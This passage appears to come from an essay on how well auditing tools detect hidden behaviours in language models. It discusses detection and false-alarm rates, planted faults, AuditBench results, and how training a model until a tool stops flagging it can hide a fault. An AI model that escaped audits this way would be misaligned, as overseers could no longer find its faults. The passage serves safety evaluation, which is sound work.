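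All of this depends on knowing the tool's two rates. To measure the first, researchers need many models known to be bad, but they have very few besides those they made bad on purpose. Such models may be unusually easy to catch, because training a model briefly on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces inside it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on planted behaviours can vary greatly with the training method, and that nobody knows whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. In *AuditBench*, average success across the tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which type future models will resemble.

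To measure the rate of false alarms, researchers need models they know to be good. If the tool flags a model that behaves well in every test, they may count this as a false alarm, but the tool may have found the kind of hidden fault it is meant to detect. The success rates in *AuditBench* don't show how often a tool flags a good model, because every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour.

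Developers can also make a tool's measured detection rate useless by training a model until the tool stops flagging it. The training may remove the fault or only the sign of it that the tool detects. The tool might then catch almost none of the models that remain bad, even though it caught 80 per cent of bad models before. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tools out of training and using them only for a final inspection. Any training after that inspection would produce a model that nobody has inspected.

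An evaluator may still be able to use the tool if she knows only a range for the share of bad models it catches. Suppose she is confident that it wrongly flags 10 per cent of good models, and knows that it catches between 20 and 80 per cent of bad ones. After a clean result, the chance that her model is bad is between about 0.22 and 0.89 per cent. If the tool might catch as few as 10 per cent of bad models, the same share as the good models it wrongly flags, she might learn nothing from a clean result.
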